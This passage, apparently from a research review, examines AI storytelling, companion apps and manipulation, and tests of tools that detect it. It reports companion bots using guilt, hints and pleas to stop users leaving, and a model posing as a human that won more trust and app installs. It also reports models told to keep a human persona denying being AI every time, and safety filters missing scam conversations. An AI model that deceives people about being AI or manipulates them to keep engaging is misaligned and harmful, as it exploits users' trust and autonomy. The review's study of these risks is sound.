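Surprise appears to help or hurt depending on how it is measured. Nabhani and colleagues suggest that more surprise disrupts a reader's engagement, and that a yes-or-no measure hides this. The result may also come from overlap between features. Comments that arouse curiosity probably tend to be surprising too, and a statistical model that includes both features can assign most of the benefit to one and a small penalty to the other. The 0.89 figure compares comments that arouse equal curiosity and suspense, so it isn't a reason for a storyteller to avoid surprises.

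Characters and ordered events together did more than curiosity, suspense and surprise to determine whether the classifier called a comment a story. Yet they raised the odds of a delta by only 9%, compared with 80% for the other three combined. Perhaps comments succeed on the forum by holding a reader's interest, which both stories and well-posed questions can do.

Several factors could still confound the main result. Commenters may tell stories when they know a subject first-hand and are trying hard, and a baseline for each commenter can't capture effort that varies between comments. Topic may matter too, because a post about dating invites more stories than one about tax and may come from someone readier to change their mind. The analysis also seems to have included replies further down each discussion, many of which weren't trying to persuade the poster. A quick "thanks" contains little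 narrative and has no chance of earning a delta, so including such comments would make stories look more effective than they are.

Two earlier studies of the forum, one also by Nabhani and colleagues, found little or no link between stories and deltas. Both used an older classifier. Nabhani and colleagues now argue that treating narrativity as a matter of degree gives more accurate results. That can't fully explain the difference, because their yes-or-no measure also showed a clear link, with odds 86% higher. The choice of classifier, the statistical controls or both must also have a large effect, which is a reason not to rely heavily on the 57% figure.

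### Testimony and facts

Together, the two sources make it plausible that personal stories help in open debate and show that a model can produce such stories on demand, but neither source measured the effect of an invented story.

In Hackenburg's political chats, by contrast, facts were more persuasive than stories in a randomised comparison. Marusich and colleagues also cite experiments in which emotional messages from models seemed less persuasive than reasoned ones. Those results are better evidence about cause and effect, but they don't contradict ARGUS. A story could be more persuasive than the average Reddit comment, which is short and often offers no evidence, and still be less persuasive than the model in the political chats, which could produce twenty factual claims in a few minutes.

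The speaker's identity may also matter. The storytelling chatbot in the political experiments told people about somebody else, while the Zurich accounts wrote in the first person. Parents in the school-zoning experiment felt more respect and trust for narrators who described experiences, though their own positions didn't detectably change. On a forum where people assume that everyone else is human, that trust might have more influence, especially when a claim depends on firsthand experience. If the story is true, a parent who says the library steps keep their son out offers evidence that no survey of visitor numbers can replace.

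## Evidence from role-play, companion apps and romance scams

Unlike the Zurich accounts, which told strangers about an invented life and moved on, invented characters in role-play and on companion apps keep talking to the same person, sometimes for months. Suppose the parent, once the child is asleep, starts chatting with the grandmother from the bedtime story and so becomes a character in it too. The grandmother asks how the evening went, remembers the child's cough from last week, and mentions what she used to give her own girls for it.

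### How much fiction people ask for

Outsiders rarely see what people ask chatbots to write, because the companies keep the records private. One exception is WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a free website and agreed to share. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) used a language model to sort WildChat's 573,453 English conversations and found requests for fiction in 34% of them. About half of those involved fan fiction, and 27% were sexually explicit. The model's labels closely matched the researchers' reading of 300 conversations.

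Two per cent of the fiction users produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell from 34% to 7.1%. One person came back more than 30 times for versions of a story about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels to the 1990s to stop her parents' forced marriage.

The sample is unusual in other ways. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, and the website belonged to Hugging Face, a platform for people who build AI models. The site required no account, which may have attracted people who wanted explicit material. The definition of fiction was broad enough to include "what if" questions about television characters. So the 34% figure is a poor guide to what most ChatGPT users do. The heavy users still matter, because they encounter any habitual slant in a model's fiction hundreds of times.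 But they also write long, detailed requests, so much of the slant in their stories may come from them rather than the model.

Many people use AI for companionship outside the specialist apps. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had used AI for company, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly through general-purpose chatbots. Four per cent did so daily.

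### A character who answers back

In Jonathan Cohen's account of identification, readers lose awareness of themselves and take on a character's feelings. In role-play, by contrast, a parent who talks with a grandmother character about their own child doesn't have to imagine being her. The parent keeps their own point of view and develops something closer to trust in another person. Moyer-Gusé's theory already allowed for trust in characters, but a character in a novel can't earn it by asking about the reader's health.

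Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, attribute the difference to three things a companion can combine. It responds to the individual user in the moment, it draws on earlier conversations so that the two seem to have a history, and its steady name, voice and apparent feelings suggest that somebody is there. A character in a book can also have a rich personality, but can't reply to the reader.

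For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, and 13 of the participants also shared parts of their chats. One woman felt her companion cared about her because he would suddenly bring up a small thing she had mentioned days before. When an autistic man complained to his companion about his family, it replied with memories of its own family, who had seemed to hate its autism, and he thought the $40 he paid was worth it.

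Another participant, lonely on a trip, sent her AI companion a photo of where she was, and it recommended a Hunan restaurant nearby. When she later found the restaurant and asked how the companion knew about it, the reply was that it had eaten there on a business trip with colleagues. She knew this was made up, but she still felt less lonely.

Nobody seems to have been harmed, but the story shows how fiction can contain a recommendation. The restaurant was real even though the business trip was invented. If the restaurant had paid for the mention, she could not have known.

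These accounts can't show how common such experiences are, especially since some of the 16 had already posted publicly about their relationships. They also can't show which features matter. Kirk and colleagues randomly gave some people a model that could draw on their previous chats, and this made no difference to how likeable, engaging or helpful they found it. Perhaps remembered details matter mainly to people who are already attached, or perhaps users overestimate the effect of memory.

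### When the user says goodbye

Most companion apps earn money from subscriptions, paid extras or advertising, so they benefit when conversations run on. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, examined what six popular apps do when a user tries to leave. GPT-4o played the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion, the researchers' system sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now", and two people classified the reply. They collected 200 replies from each app. (The paper calls these "real farewells", but no human was leaving.)

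The replies were emotionally manipulative in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai, an average of 37.4% across the five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies.

It is less clear that anyone at the companies planned this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to randomly selected popular characters, and a cheerful goodbye would not suit a character such as a jealous vampire. Some of the replies may have come from a model staying in character or repeating how people part in romantic fiction. But Flourish's result shows that an app can avoid such replies.

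De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a kind farewell or one of five lines taken from the audit. People could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people only read such an exchange and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

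| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting at something still to tell | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Describing physical restraint | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| Suggesting that it is too soon to go | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
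| Claiming to need the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

(Another 3% of the manipulative replies simply ignored the goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used two tactics.)

Every tactic kept people in the conversation longer than an ordinary farewell did. The paper's headline figure, a rise in engagement of up to 14 times, is so large mainly because people who got an ordinary farewell wrote almost nothing. The most effective tactic added three or four messages and less than a minute and a half to the conversation.

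The researchers read 250 of the chats in which participants kept writing, and in about three quarters of them the person repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite about it, even after the chatbot had just "grabbed" them by the arm. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained why people stayed. Anger helped explain the extra messages, and curiosity explained why the hint worked.

Hinting at something and stopping just before telling it is an old device of serial fiction. In Nabhani and colleagues' analysis of Reddit comments, curiosity about missing details also had the strongest link with changed minds. Hinting worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen in a further experiment with 1,160 people. This suggests that the tactic doesn't need a relationship, although neither chat was long enough to build much of one.

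People who read the cruder lines, about restraint or neediness, were much more inclined to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hint had no such effect, although readers rated it as more manipulative than an ordinary reply. The ordinary reply in this experiment was rather curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have made the hint look better. Still, a company that relied only on complaints would probably remove the lines about restraint and keep the hint.

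Leaving an AI companion for good can be harder than ending a single chat. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants had decided to delete her app after an exam, but the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". Another participant's companion insulted her, told her what to wear, and threatened to kill himself when she tried to leave him. A user had based the character on a mentally ill man in a book she didn't know, so the threat may have come from the fiction rather than from any commercial strategy. It still frightened her, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

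The link to money was clearer in a third case. A woman's AI companion would act angry and block her, and the messages she needed to win it back used up her free daily allowance, after which she had to pay to send more. Chen and Hiniker use the term "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs like this, which exploit people's impulse to build and look after relationships. Although interviews can show that a quarrel led to a payment, they can't show that anyone designed it for that purpose.

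### Role-play that carries over into life

Namvarpour and colleagues collected 17,053 passages from 3,930 Reddit posts about AI companions that a language model judged relevant to teenagers. They couldn't verify anyone's age, and they paraphrased the posts to protect users' privacy.

One user sometimes remembered an event and couldn't tell whether it had happened in ordinary life or in a chat. Green and Brock suggested that vivid scenes leave memories resembling those of real events, and this could be an extreme case. But it is only one person's report, and role-play differs from reading because the user took part in the conversation, so part of the memory is true.

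Another user noticed their personality becoming more like those of the characters they played. A third felt guilty about pursuing someone at school, as though it would hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real.

Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts that mentioned attachment, distress or overuse, so they were bound to find trouble, and they don't claim to know how common it is. Given that search, the same posts describe a striking amount of help. One person tried out different pronouns with a chatbot and realised that their assigned gender didn't fit. Another practised romantic conversations and then found the confidence to tell a crush. A third found it easier to describe panic through a scene than to explain it directly. The distance that fiction provides helped in these cases. It lowers readers' guard, which makes them easier to mislead but also lets them approach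 painful subjects more freely.

Experiments on AI companions in general have had mixed results. The review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites research in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing in a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. It also cites a study in which daily texting with a human peer worked better.

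Longer studies are less encouraging. Kirk and colleagues found no discernible benefit to people's psychological and social health after four weeks of conversations. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) reports on a survey of 1,182 Character.AI users, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because people spent less time with other humans. But the study didn't randomly assign users to companionship, and nearly two thirds of them didn't answer the second survey. None of this research separates the effects of role-play from those of having someone to talk to, so the evidence that role-play itself helps comes mostly from what users report.

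### A week with two strangers

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal with an invented life befriends or courts someone online, often for weeks, and then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from these operations, most of them trafficked into the work. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% did nothing but find targets and build their trust by text. All 34 insiders who were asked about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily to polish messages, translate them or draft replies. None described a model running the whole trust-building stage by itself. Insiders said the main reason was cost, since forced labour was still cheaper.

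The researchers then tested whether a model could do it. Volunteers agreed to chat with two people on WhatsApp for a week, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each, in a study of how relationships form online. One was actually a language model, mainly Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a made-up career, family and hobbies. The human partners had similar personas and followed the same general plan, and all conversations stayed platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

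The 22 people who finished the week trusted the model more than the human partners overall (p = 0.007, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time if there were no real difference). The model scored clearly higher on emotional trust and felt connection, but not on reliability. When the model suggested installing an app, 46% did so, compared with 18% when the human partners suggested it.

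With 22 people, those percentages amount to about ten against four, so the true gap could be much smaller or larger. The model also recommended a productivity app while the humans recommended a puzzle app, and some people have more use for one than the other. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, who took part as one of their work duties. Professional scammers have months of practice and may face violence if they fail. Asking someone to install a free app is also a much smaller request than asking them to hand over savings.

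The model's advantage may have been mostly attentiveness. Participants sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages, and one called it "a very good listener". But its invented life helped in at least one case by supplying an innocent explanation. A suspicious participant asked the partner whether he was using AI to answer, and he replied that he was typing between work projects. The participant ended up convinced that he was a programmer who worked from home and missed his parents and his favourite food.

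### Story, relationship and deception

That week combined an invented life, a developing relationship and a lie about who was writing. No participant knew they were talking to a model, so the results can't show how much the lie contributed.

Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, separated the effect of a partner's answers from the effect of deception about who wrote them. Their 492 participants, all German students, answered a series of questions and, after each one, read a partner's answer to the same question. Some answers came from real students and others from characters that PaLM 2, an older Google model, had invented. The researchers also varied whether participants believed the partner was human or AI. Afterwards, participants chose one of nine pictures of overlapping circles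 to show how close they felt to the partner.

When the questions were personal and everyone believed the partner was human, participants rated their closeness to the invented characters at 4.48 and to the real students at 3.85. Ratings did not differ significantly after small talk. The characters used more words about themselves, emotions and other people, and participants felt somewhat closer to partners who did so (a correlation of 0.24). Real people are presumably more guarded with a stranger because confiding carries risks for them that an invented character doesn't face.

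Believing that the partner was AI lowered closeness from 4.17 to 3.72 on average, whether a human or an AI had written the answers. Closeness still rose by about a point over the session for people who believed this. According to the paper's title, AI does better "only when labelled as human", but the test of whether the label changed the AI's advantage was not statistically significant.

The partners' answers had all been prepared in advance, so they were not replies to anything the participants said. The closeness came from reading about a life, real or invented, and sharing something about one's own. The experiment is therefore better evidence about story and disclosure than about a relationship that develops over time.

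Kirk and colleagues' trial is better evidence about relationships, because its participants knew they were talking to AI. The researchers adjusted the inner workings of a Llama model to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style that includes humour, simulated emotion, interest in the user and claims of lived experience. For four weeks, 2,028 adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday.

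The warmer, relationship-seeking versions made people feel more understood than the colder ones did, by 10 points out of 100, and sadder when conversations ended, by 6. People stayed attached even as the appeal faded. They found the warmer versions 11 points more engaging in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. The warmer versions also raised reliance, which included acting on the model's advice, by 2.7 points. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6, so the subject of the conversation affected reliance more than the model's manner did.

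A false identity therefore seems to strengthen closeness without being necessary for it. The effect of invented life stories is harder to judge, because Kirk and colleagues' trial combined them with jokes and sympathy. This research also has a large gap, as it measures closeness, trust, time spent and one installed app, but not whether a role-play character can change what people believe about the world. Nobody has tested whether a parent who chats with the grandmother every night, and may well miss her when the app closes, would also believe what she says about syrup.

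### Why content filters missed the scams

Developers often run chatbot messages through automatic filters that look for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three of these filters on 250 week-long romance-baiting conversations that GPT-4.1 had written for the test. Specialists in such scams checked 40% of the conversations for realism.

OpenAI's filter flagged 18.8% of the conversations, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0%, and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. The researchers checked what had triggered the flags and found that every one was a false alarm, so the filters had detected none of the manipulation. One flag classified an affectionate joke about somebody's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did much better with cruder frauds, flagging 97.6% of fake tax demands.

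The comparison is a little unfair because the other two filters are designed to detect abusive language, and they missed the tax scams as well. But the main difficulty would remain with a better filter. These conversations covered only the friendly weeks before anyone asks for money, and a kind person might have written any of the messages. The deception lay in who was writing and why, which no single message showed.

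Asking the partner directly whether it was an AI did not help either. Gressel and colleagues gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 a human persona and told them to maintain it, then asked them five plain questions, such as "Are you a bot?", 20 times each. The models denied being AI every time.

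## Tests of tools that detect manipulative stories

The filters that missed the romance scams were looking mainly for abusive language, which friendly messages don't contain. A tool that checks stories could look for at least four things: signs that AI wrote the text, a manipulative phrase or cue, a slant that comes from what the whole story leaves out, or one storyline that many texts repeat. Each needs different input, and each would treat the sleep-syrup story differently.

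| What the tool looks for | What it needs | What it would probably make of the syrup story |
|---|---|---|
| AI authorship | The text, plus human and AI writing to learn from | Flag it, along with a harmless version in which the girl falls asleep to the sound of rain |
| A manipulative cue | The text, plus a definition of each cue | Perhaps notice the mockery of the uncle, but not the sponsor |
| Slant by omission | The text, plus an independent record of what the writer could have told | Find nothing, unless somebody supplies evidence about syrup and small children |
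| A repeated storyline | A large collection of texts | Find nothing in one copy, but notice if thousands of stories feature the same bottle |

(Recognising that a text is a story at all, as the ARGUS classifier did on Reddit, is another task again.)

Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at the others. If a human copywriter wrote the syrup story, a perfect authorship tool would not flag it. If a model wrote an honest story about a stepmother who shames a child, the authorship tool and the cue tool might both flag it, although the story manipulates nobody. The researchers below each tested one part of the job, and none tested a tool on stories a model had written to manipulate readers.

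### Whether AI wrote it

Most authorship tools rely on style, such as favourite words and sentence patterns, which is easy to disguise. Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues (*StoryScope*, 2026) cite work in which further training a model on human writing cut the detection rate for its creative writing from 97% to 3%. They wanted to know whether plot and character could reveal AI authorship instead.

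They took 10,272 published short stories, had a model infer a writing prompt from each one, and gave those prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The result was 61,608 stories averaging almost 5,000 words. GPT-5.1 summarised 600 of the stories in a fixed format, compared the ones that shared a prompt, and proposed questions that might tell the authors apart, such as how often a story jumps in time. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 of these questions for every story. Its answers agreed well with people's on a sample of 240 (a kappa of 0.84, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). They then trained a classifier to guess each story's author from the answers.

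Using only the 257 questions unrelated to style, the classifier scored 93.2% (the average of its F1 scores for human and AI stories) on stories it had not seen. Readers in the Villanova experiments, by comparison, did no better than guessing. When the researchers had Gemini edit the clichés and purple prose out of 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell only from 95.5% to 93.9%.

Some of the differences between the AI and human stories are large. The narrator explained the theme in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. Bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest, were the main way of showing emotion in 81% of the AI stories and 38% of the human ones. The AI stories also had no subplots in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for the human stories.

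Programs trained on the raw text scored higher still, at 99.7% or above. But Binoculars, a ready-made detector not trained on these stories, scored only 55.9%. So the near-perfect scores came from tools trained on stories by the same five models, written from the same kind of prompt. A publisher doesn't usually know which model an author used, or how much the author rewrote afterwards.

A reliable tool for detecting AI authorship would be most useful against invented personas, because the deception there is the claim that a person lived through the events. But Russell and colleagues needed long stories to measure fine details of plot, and the Zurich team's Reddit comments were short. AI fiction also tends to spell out its moral, which helps identify it but may make it less suited to covert persuasion, because readers can disagree with a stated lesson more easily than with an implied one.

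### Manipulative cues in conversation

Google DeepMind's figures for how often Gemini 3 Pro manipulates people come from an LLM judge, which is used to detect eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other people, making someone doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. To check the judge, Akbulut and colleagues took 499 model replies from 271 conversations and collected 5,401 annotations from crowd workers, outside experts and their own team.

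On clear examples, which two to five professors had labelled, the judge was right 94.8% of the time. The researchers then made a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged, with no obvious negatives. Two people labelled each reply, and the updated judge agreed with these labels only 57.3% of the time. About 30% of its flags were wrong by the same standard.

Akbulut and colleagues also had experts label a small number of the hard cases. The experts' agreement with the judge was 0.15 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses a scale like kappa's, and their agreement with ordinary annotators was −0.046. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge has learned a more stable idea of manipulation than laypeople have. That may be true, but 0.15 is barely better than chance. Low agreement is to be expected on hard cases, but the cues in a story would mostly be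 this hard to judge. The validation also used only conversations about public policy, so nobody knows how well the judge would work on fiction.

*CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios, such as someone choosing between two smartwatches. Each model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses, then talked for four turns with GPT-4o, which played the user. A GPT-4o judge scored the conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than 30 points out of 150. GPT-5.4 scored significantly lower, although it is about as capable.

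Fourteen people also scored 1,680 of the conversations. After Yue and colleagues adjusted for each person's scoring habits, the correlation with the judge was 0.459, which means that the judge's scores account for about a fifth of the variation in people's scores (0.459² = 0.21). They call this strong evidence that the judge is reliable and cite a very small p-value, but the p-value shows only that the true correlation is very unlikely to be zero. The judge was also told to count even "one extra empathetic sentence" if the model had planned it, and not to give a zero lightly, so the totals may be too high.

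The judge identified the model's plans from the private reasoning that the model wrote before each reply. Two of the three most common strategies in the results involve hiding an aim behind neutral or cooperative words, which is hard to establish from the words alone. A reader of the syrup story has only the text, but the company that runs the app can also see the system prompt, where the line about syrup would be better evidence than anything in the grandmother's speech.

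### Fear and guilt in honest fiction

A novel about the guilt-tripping father in Klenk's example might help readers recognise a guilt trip at home. A tool that looks for appeals to guilt therefore has to distinguish manipulation between characters from manipulation of the reader.

*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the best-known collection of manipulative dialogue, wasn't designed to make that distinction. The researchers collected 4,000 exchanges from film scripts and had students judge whether one character was manipulating the other. A tool trained on these labels could work exactly as intended and still flag a film about a bullying husband while passing the syrup story, because the grandmother in it is kind to everyone.

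Manipulation was hard to detect even between characters. While preparing the collection, Wang and colleagues checked 1,378 exchanges that GPT-4 had flagged as manipulative and agreed with only 464 of the flags, or about a third. A current model would probably do better than GPT-4, which is old. But emotion offered little help in telling manipulative exchanges from the others, because joy and anger were the most common emotions in both. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) adds that film dialogue is more dramatic than everyday talk, so its researchers gathered 5,000 examples from web videos instead.

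Frightening language may not be what makes manipulation effective. In the DeepMind experiments, people's beliefs and behaviour changed less in conversations with more appeals to fear or guilt, while beliefs changed more in conversations where the model more often maligned others or sowed doubt about the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, but a tool that counted frightening passages could flag harmless ghost stories and failed attempts at persuasion.

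### When annotators disagree

To score a tool, researchers need to know which texts are manipulative, and people disagree about that. Three students judged each exchange in MentalManip, and their agreement on whether it was manipulative was 0.596 on a scale like kappa. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), which studied conversations between AI agents, had two annotators rate the same transcript in 53 cases. They gave the same answers 68% of the time, for a kappa of only 0.27. Annotators agreed with the automatic scorer more often, 75% of the time, for a kappa of 0.45.

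If individual annotators are erratic, a consistent scorer can match each of them more often than they match each other, even if it shares a blind spot with all of them. Higher agreement therefore doesn't show that the scorer understands manipulation better than people do. Training annotators carefully would remove some of their disagreement, but not all. Philosophers have argued for years about whether manipulation must be hidden or intended, and two thoughtful annotators may disagree about this too. A scorer's measured accuracy then depends partly on whose opinions were used as the correct answers.

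### One storyline across many posts

Some manipulation becomes visible only when somebody reads thousands of texts together. Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026), in *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, built a system to find storylines of the kind that state-backed propaganda campaigns spread. It works in six steps:

1. **Collect.** The researchers gathered 1,255,895 posts from X, Reddit and Telegram, four fifths of them in German. Most came from searches for German politicians and parties, and the posts on X dated from the weeks before the February 2025 election.
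2. **Filter.** A Qwen model read each post and kept those that resembled a documented campaign. Its instructions included examples of such campaigns and told it to pass ordinary criticism of the government.
3. **Convert to numbers.** Another model turned each remaining post into a list of 4,096 numbers, so that similar posts got similar lists. The researchers told it to attend to manipulative intent rather than topic.
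4. **Compress.** A standard program reduced each list to five numbers, because grouping posts by thousands of numbers takes too much computing.
5. **Group.** A clustering program looked for dense groups of similar posts and left stragglers out. With a minimum group size of 400, it found 41 groups and left out 29.7% of the posts.
6. **Label.** A larger Qwen model summarised each group in a sentence that named the claim, the enemy and the manipulative angle.

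The largest group contained 15,379 posts. Its label describes a government that deliberately endangers German children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes. The label of the second largest, with 10,450 posts, describes Western elites who sacrifice peace for a proxy war so that lobbyists can profit.

To check the filter, one person judged 100 posts it had kept and 100 it had rejected, without knowing which were which. Precision was 0.66, so about a third of the kept posts were false alarms, and recall was 0.92. Both figures somewhat overstate the filter's accuracy, because the researchers replaced any post the rater found borderline.

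Another problem with the recall figure is that half of the audited posts were ones the filter had kept. The two figures imply that the rater found about 66 manipulative posts among the 100 kept and about six among the 100 rejected. When discussing computing costs, Schneider and colleagues mention keeping one post in ten. If the filter kept that proportion of 1,000 posts, it would catch 66 manipulative ones and miss 54 (6% of 900), so recall would be 66/120, or 0.55. Six posts are too few for a precise estimate, but the filter could easily be missing far more than 8% of manipulative posts.

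One false alarm was a post whose writer would vote for a politician only if the programme included "remigration", a slogan for sending migrants away. The model classified it as propaganda about a threat to national identity, but the human rater judged it to be a private citizen's radical opinion. Schneider and colleagues argue that the grouping step removes such errors, since stray posts don't form dense groups. That should work for odd mistakes, but not for an opinion that thousands of people sincerely hold and express with the same slogan, because their posts will form a dense group too. The audit covered only the filter, so it can't show how many posts in the 41 groups belong there. The wording of posts also can't show that anyone coordinated them. An investigator would need to know who posted what and when.

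The general approach still suits AI fiction fairly well. Rettberg and Wigers noticed GPT-4o-mini's small-town homecomings only because they had collected thousands of stories, and someone with enough bedtime stories from one app could count how often a grandmother owns a bottle. But the stories are hard to get. Political posts are public, while a story written for one family stays in a private chat that usually only the family and the company can see.

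### Mistakes in reading for framing

A tool that judges a whole story also has to take in all of it. In *Listening Between the Lines*, Gupta, Saxena and colleagues (2025) describe how a model can fail at this. They had Llama-3-8B, a small and now old model, read passages from podcast transcripts and decide whether each one framed its subject as a social, moral, security, financial, health or legal matter. An expert checked 600 of its answers. Accuracy ranged from 76% for passages the model labelled social to 32% for those it labelled legal.

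The model often relied on keywords instead of the theme. When a speaker described the pleasure of flying a wartime aeroplane, it chose the label "security" because of words like "war birds". Sometimes it seemed to draw its evidence only from the first 50 words of a passage. In the story about Vera and the library, a model that did this might miss the moment when somebody switches off the lights. The model also cited evidence that didn't exist. For example, it labelled a passage about reviving neglected crops "legal" and cited the words "law", "regulation" and "court", none of which appeared there.

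Gemini 3 Flash's answers about 5,000-word stories suggest that newer models read much better. Invented or weak reasons may be a more lasting problem, because people find them convincing. In the study of political posts, the human rater accepted 95.5% of the model's explanations but rejected about a third of its flags. A moderator who checks only whether an explanation sounds sensible will therefore accept many false alarms.

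### What the story leaves out

Omission is the hardest of the four to detect because the evidence isn't in the text. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) describes it as leaving out facts that people need to judge an article's main point properly, even if every sentence is accurate. Its example is an article that reports a 15% rise in crime without mentioning that the police had changed how they count incidents. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) points out that checking each fact separately will find nothing wrong, so a tool has to compare different possible selections of facts.

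Occasionally, readers can detect manipulation from the text alone. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) discusses a German newspaper's report on a poll about the political leanings of a public broadcaster. The newspaper gave the 22% who considered the broadcaster left-wing their own subheading, but the percentages in the article didn't add up to 100, so some answers had to be missing. Other clues include a lack of opposing voices and very unequal space for each side. These clues are much less useful for stories. Vera's story has no opposing voice because it follows Vera, and the same is true of almost any story told from one character's point of view.

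A news story can be checked for omissions against other reports of the same event. *What's in the News?* (Zhukova, Ruas and colleagues, 2023) proposed a system to look for omission together with bias in what an outlet includes and which sources it uses. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) had a model list what news articles omitted and sorted the results into eight types, such as missing background and missing comparisons. But any text leaves out nearly everything, so a model can always name an omission, and it is harder to decide whether a reader needed the missing information.

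Given the eight facts about the library, a tool could report that Vera's story leaves out the steps, the leaking roof and Leo. JANUS could measure omission this way because it used invented facts. In a real town, somebody has to compile the list. If the council does it and forgets the missing bus, the tool will treat the council's slant as the truth. Even with a complete list, the tool wouldn't catch a story that includes every fact but is still slanted.

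There may be no record to check fiction against. If Vera's library is imaginary, nobody can look up whether it had a lift, and the writer had no duty to put Leo in it. Likewise, nothing happened to the girl who drank the syrup except what the story tells. There is medical evidence about real syrups and real six-year-olds, but to use it, a tool would have to work out what the story implies about the world, find the relevant research, and decide whether the implication goes too far. That might be possible for a dose or a law, but it is hard to imagine what record would settle whether people are happier when they go back to their home town.

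### Why most flags could be wrong

Even a good detection tool can produce mostly false alarms when manipulative stories are rare. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 stories, 100 are manipulative. A tool that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900 produces 495 false alarms, more than five times the number of correct detections.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
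| Manipulative | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Not manipulative | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 flags (about 15%) are correct. The tool's maker could truthfully advertise it as 95% accurate, since it classifies 9,495 of the 10,000 stories correctly, but a tool that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate. For even half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

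Real false-alarm rates may be well above 5%, and a benchmark can understate them if its harmless examples are too easy. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) tested a program that spots bad arguments. The program wrongly flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own harmless examples. When the researchers chose sound arguments that more closely resembled the fallacies, and three people confirmed that they were sound, it flagged 30 of 53 (56.6%). An equivalent test for a tool that checks stories would use honest stories about frightened children and loving grandmothers.

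A platform could have people review the 585 flagged stories, but reviewers may not agree with one another much more than the annotators did. If the platform acted on the flags automatically, it would penalise 495 honest stories along with 90 manipulative ones. A much larger share of the flags would be right if the tool were used on a source that somebody already had reason to suspect. If half of an app's 10,000 stories were manipulative, the tool would catch 4,500 of them and wrongly flag 250 honest ones, so about 95% of its flags would be right.

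## Ways to limit the influence, and how well they work

Detection tools work only after a story has been written, and perhaps after someone has read it to a child. Developers can act earlier by training a model to follow rules. Readers can prepare themselves or hear a correction afterwards, and the law can penalise the company behind the story. Researchers have tested few of these measures on stories, and most of those tests used stories written by people.

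### Rules for the model

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, ranks instructions by authority. Its "root" rules rank highest, and nobody can override them. Instructions from OpenAI rank next, followed by those from the developer (a business that builds an app on the model) and then those from the user.

Some of the rules fit slanted stories well. Under one, a model must never steer a user in pursuit of its own agenda, including by concealing relevant facts or through "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints". That covers what Vera's story does to Leo, which most detection tools would miss. Another forbids the model to adopt extra goals, such as selling upgrades for OpenAI.

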